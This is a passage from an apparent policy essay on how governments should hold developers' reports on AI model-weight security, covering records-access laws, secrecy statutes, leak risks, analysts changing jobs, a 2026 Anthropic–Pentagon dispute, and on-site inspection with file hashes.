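Outsiders might also get a report without hacking, by requesting it under the US Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can ask an agency for its records, and the agency must hand them over unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers confidential business information, which would probably protect most of a report on weight security. Another covers anything that a separate statute requires the agency to keep secret. The second is safer for developers, because the agency doesn't have to show each time that the company treats the information as confidential. A new statute has to cite this exemption explicitly, so developers would lose the protection if the drafters left the citation out.

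The EU has similar rules on access to documents. Its institutions can refuse to release a document if its release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Refusals on grounds of public security have no such exception, so public security would be a stronger ground for the AI Office to use. The confidentiality clause in Article 78 of the AI Act also supports withholding the report.

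The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is one of two American laws written specifically to protect security details. It covers what companies choose to tell the Department of Homeland Security about protecting systems such as power grids. Officials can't release this information under federal or state records laws, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company supplied it in good faith. These protections are meant to encourage companies to be frank. But they apply only to voluntary submissions, so a compulsory report on model weights wouldn't qualify unless Congress changed the law. A voluntary scheme would let a company leave out its worst-protected copy of the weights.

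Nuclear power is a closer match, because plants must submit their security plans. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats details of guards, alarms and barriers as "safeguards information", which people can see only if they need it for their work and pass a background check that includes fingerprints. The rules bind the plant's staff and contractors as well as officials. The same coverage makes sense for model weights, since a description of the defences can leak from the developer as easily as from the government.

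Under rules this strict, a developer might stop publishing even harmless facts for fear of breaking the law. The statute would have to list what developers may still publish, such as the security level and the number of people who can copy the weights. Independent researchers, some of whom might have found flaws in the rest, would lose access to it.

| Law | Covers compulsory reports? | Main way round the secrecy | Maximum prison term for an official who leaks |
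|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | The president may allow release if secrecy would harm national defence | 1 year |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act | No | Congress and criminal investigators may see it | 1 year |
| Nuclear safeguards information | Yes | Anyone who needs it and passes the checks may see it | Longer than 1 year for the most serious deliberate breaches |
| Classification | Yes, for the government's own version | Cleared officials who need it may see it | 10 years |

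The exception in the first row is the broadest, because it depends on one person's judgement of what national defence requires. A president could use it to publish a developer's report over the developer's objections.

Leaking classified information carries the heaviest penalties. A company's own papers don't become classified just because the government wants them kept secret, but an agency can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal more than they do separately. A file containing five developers' reports could well meet that test.

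Classification also causes delays and limits who can read a file. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer waiting that long for clearance could not discuss its own classified file with the agency in the meantime. State regulators and most outside experts could not read the file at all.

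Penalties deter an official who has a career to lose, but a foreign hacker can ignore them. A dedicated secrecy law covered the chemical plants' plans, but it didn't keep the intruder out. Heavy penalties can also silence an official who wants to reveal that her agency has ignored a dangerous weakness. She needs a lawful way to take the report to a congressional committee or to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside an agency.

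### More readers and more copies

Each agency that receives a complete copy becomes another place to break into. If BIS gave the five files to three other agencies, and each of the four had an independent 3% chance of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose them that year would be 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11%. Sharing with allies adds more copies, held under laws that the developer's own government can't enforce.

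An intelligence service that receives a secret from another service may not, as a rule, pass it on without that service's permission. This rule limits where copies go if everyone obeys it, but nobody can easily check whether they do.

A stricter design is for BIS to answer allies' questions without sharing the reports. Suppose an ally learns that hackers can get into one brand of network device. It asks BIS whether any American developer uses that brand, and BIS checks the reports and warns the two that do. The ally never sees a report and may not learn the developers' names. However, the ally has to know what to ask, and BIS needs someone on duty when the question arrives. The ally's experts also can't look through the reports for weaknesses that BIS has missed.

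Government staff who read the reports can take what they learn to a new job. An analyst who has read five developers' reports knows which clouds they use, how strong their security is, and perhaps which unreleased models they have, and any of the five might want to hire her. Even if she copies nothing and means to be discreet, she can't forget what she read about the other four when her new employer asks whether its plans look sensible.

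Governments could follow the American rule that a senior bank examiner can't take paid work from a bank she recently examined until a year after she leaves the government. EU officials remain bound by professional secrecy after they leave, but their former employer will rarely know what they say in private meetings.

A waiting period would hurt recruitment, because AI companies are the main alternative employers for the people an agency needs. The government could pay analysts while they wait. If one of five analysts left each year on a salary of $200,000, this would cost $200,000 a year, which is little compared with the value of what that analyst knows. Another option is to let each analyst read the reports of only two developers, but then nobody could compare all five developers.

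### When the government is the threat

Secrecy laws mostly protect a company from outsiders, but the government itself may want to use a report against the company that wrote it. A 2026 dispute shows how far the US government was willing to go against a developer, though there is no sign that it used a security report.

Anthropic let the Pentagon use its models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to allow "all lawful uses". He warned that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it.

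In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another procurement law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person", while the law in the California case covers risks from an "adversary". The majority found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

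The case may not be over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

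The dispute matters for reporting because the 2024 scheme relied on the same Act that Hegseth threatened to use. An official who wanted a model without its developer's restrictions could use the inventory to find a cloud host with a copy, then pressure the host instead of the developer. An official could also use the inventory to enforce a blacklist. The Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products, and it would have known whom to ask if it had a list of customers' fine-tuned versions.

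Officials might also use a developer's frank admission of weakness to justify blacklisting it. The broader definition of supply chain risk makes this easier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may extend the law to American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. Favouring a competitor would be harder to detect. For example, an official could tell a big customer about one developer's weaknesses but not another's.

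An accurate report can also protect a developer from its government. The Pentagon justified the blacklisting in a four-page memo, claiming among other things that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government didn't rebut this evidence and then backed away from the claim. If another agency had already held a verified report on who could access the deployed models, the Pentagon might have found the claim harder to make.

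Congress could reduce the danger by limiting what officials may do with a report. Under American census law, the Census Bureau may use people's answers only to produce statistics, and other agencies can't use them against the people who gave them. A similar law could let officials use reports on weight security only to protect the weights. It could also place the reports in an agency that buys no AI models, and require the agency to log each time someone reads a report, so that an inspector general could check the log.

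This would rule out some of the best uses of the information. A defence ministry could no longer use the reports to choose a supplier, and a regulator could not fine a company for a weakness it had admitted. Kolt and colleagues suggest a narrower law that could protect honest admissions and still punish false reports, but a developer could then admit to poor security every year and do nothing about it.

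A later government can also remove such limits. Congress suspended the secrecy of census answers in 1942, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names of Japanese Americans living in the Washington area. A developer worried about a future government has reason to want today's government to hold less information.

### Reading without taking away

An agency could hold only each developer's security level and leave the details with the developer. The Pentagon does something similar with many of its contractors, who submit a score and keep the underlying security plan themselves. A thief who stole five developers' security levels would learn which developer to attack first but not how to get in. However, a score without the details behind it can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices, as MORSE's was.

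Officials can read the details at the company instead of storing copies themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, lets a country keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises under its standard agreement, as long as inspectors can return to examine it again. BIS could have done something similar using the inspection power in the Defense Production Act.

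Under this arrangement, two analysts might visit a developer each quarter and read the full inventory, the alarm settings and the list of unfixed flaws in a closed room. The only written records they would take away are the security level and a list of promised repairs with deadlines. The central store would hold very little worth stealing, although the analysts would still remember some of what they had read.

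The company could change the document between visits, for example to remove a weakness it had promised to fix. To guard against this, the analysts could take away a hash of the file, from which a thief could learn almost nothing. At the next visit, the company would produce the old version, and the analysts would check it against the hash and compare it with the new version. A matching hash would not show that the document was true.

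Reading on site would make some warnings harder to give. If an intelligence agency wanted to find out quietly which developers used a certain device, it would have to ask all five companies, including those that didn't need to know of its interest, or send people to five reading rooms. Reading on site would also hinder officials in an emergency. In the Friday-night theft, an inventory locked in the developer's building would not have helped until officials knew which developer to call.

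The agency could deal with this by keeping the page of emergency contacts and adding a list of the data centres that hold each developer's weights. The list might help a thief, but officials would need it within minutes in an emergency. They can usually wait a few days for details such as what sets off an alarm or which supplier made a lock.
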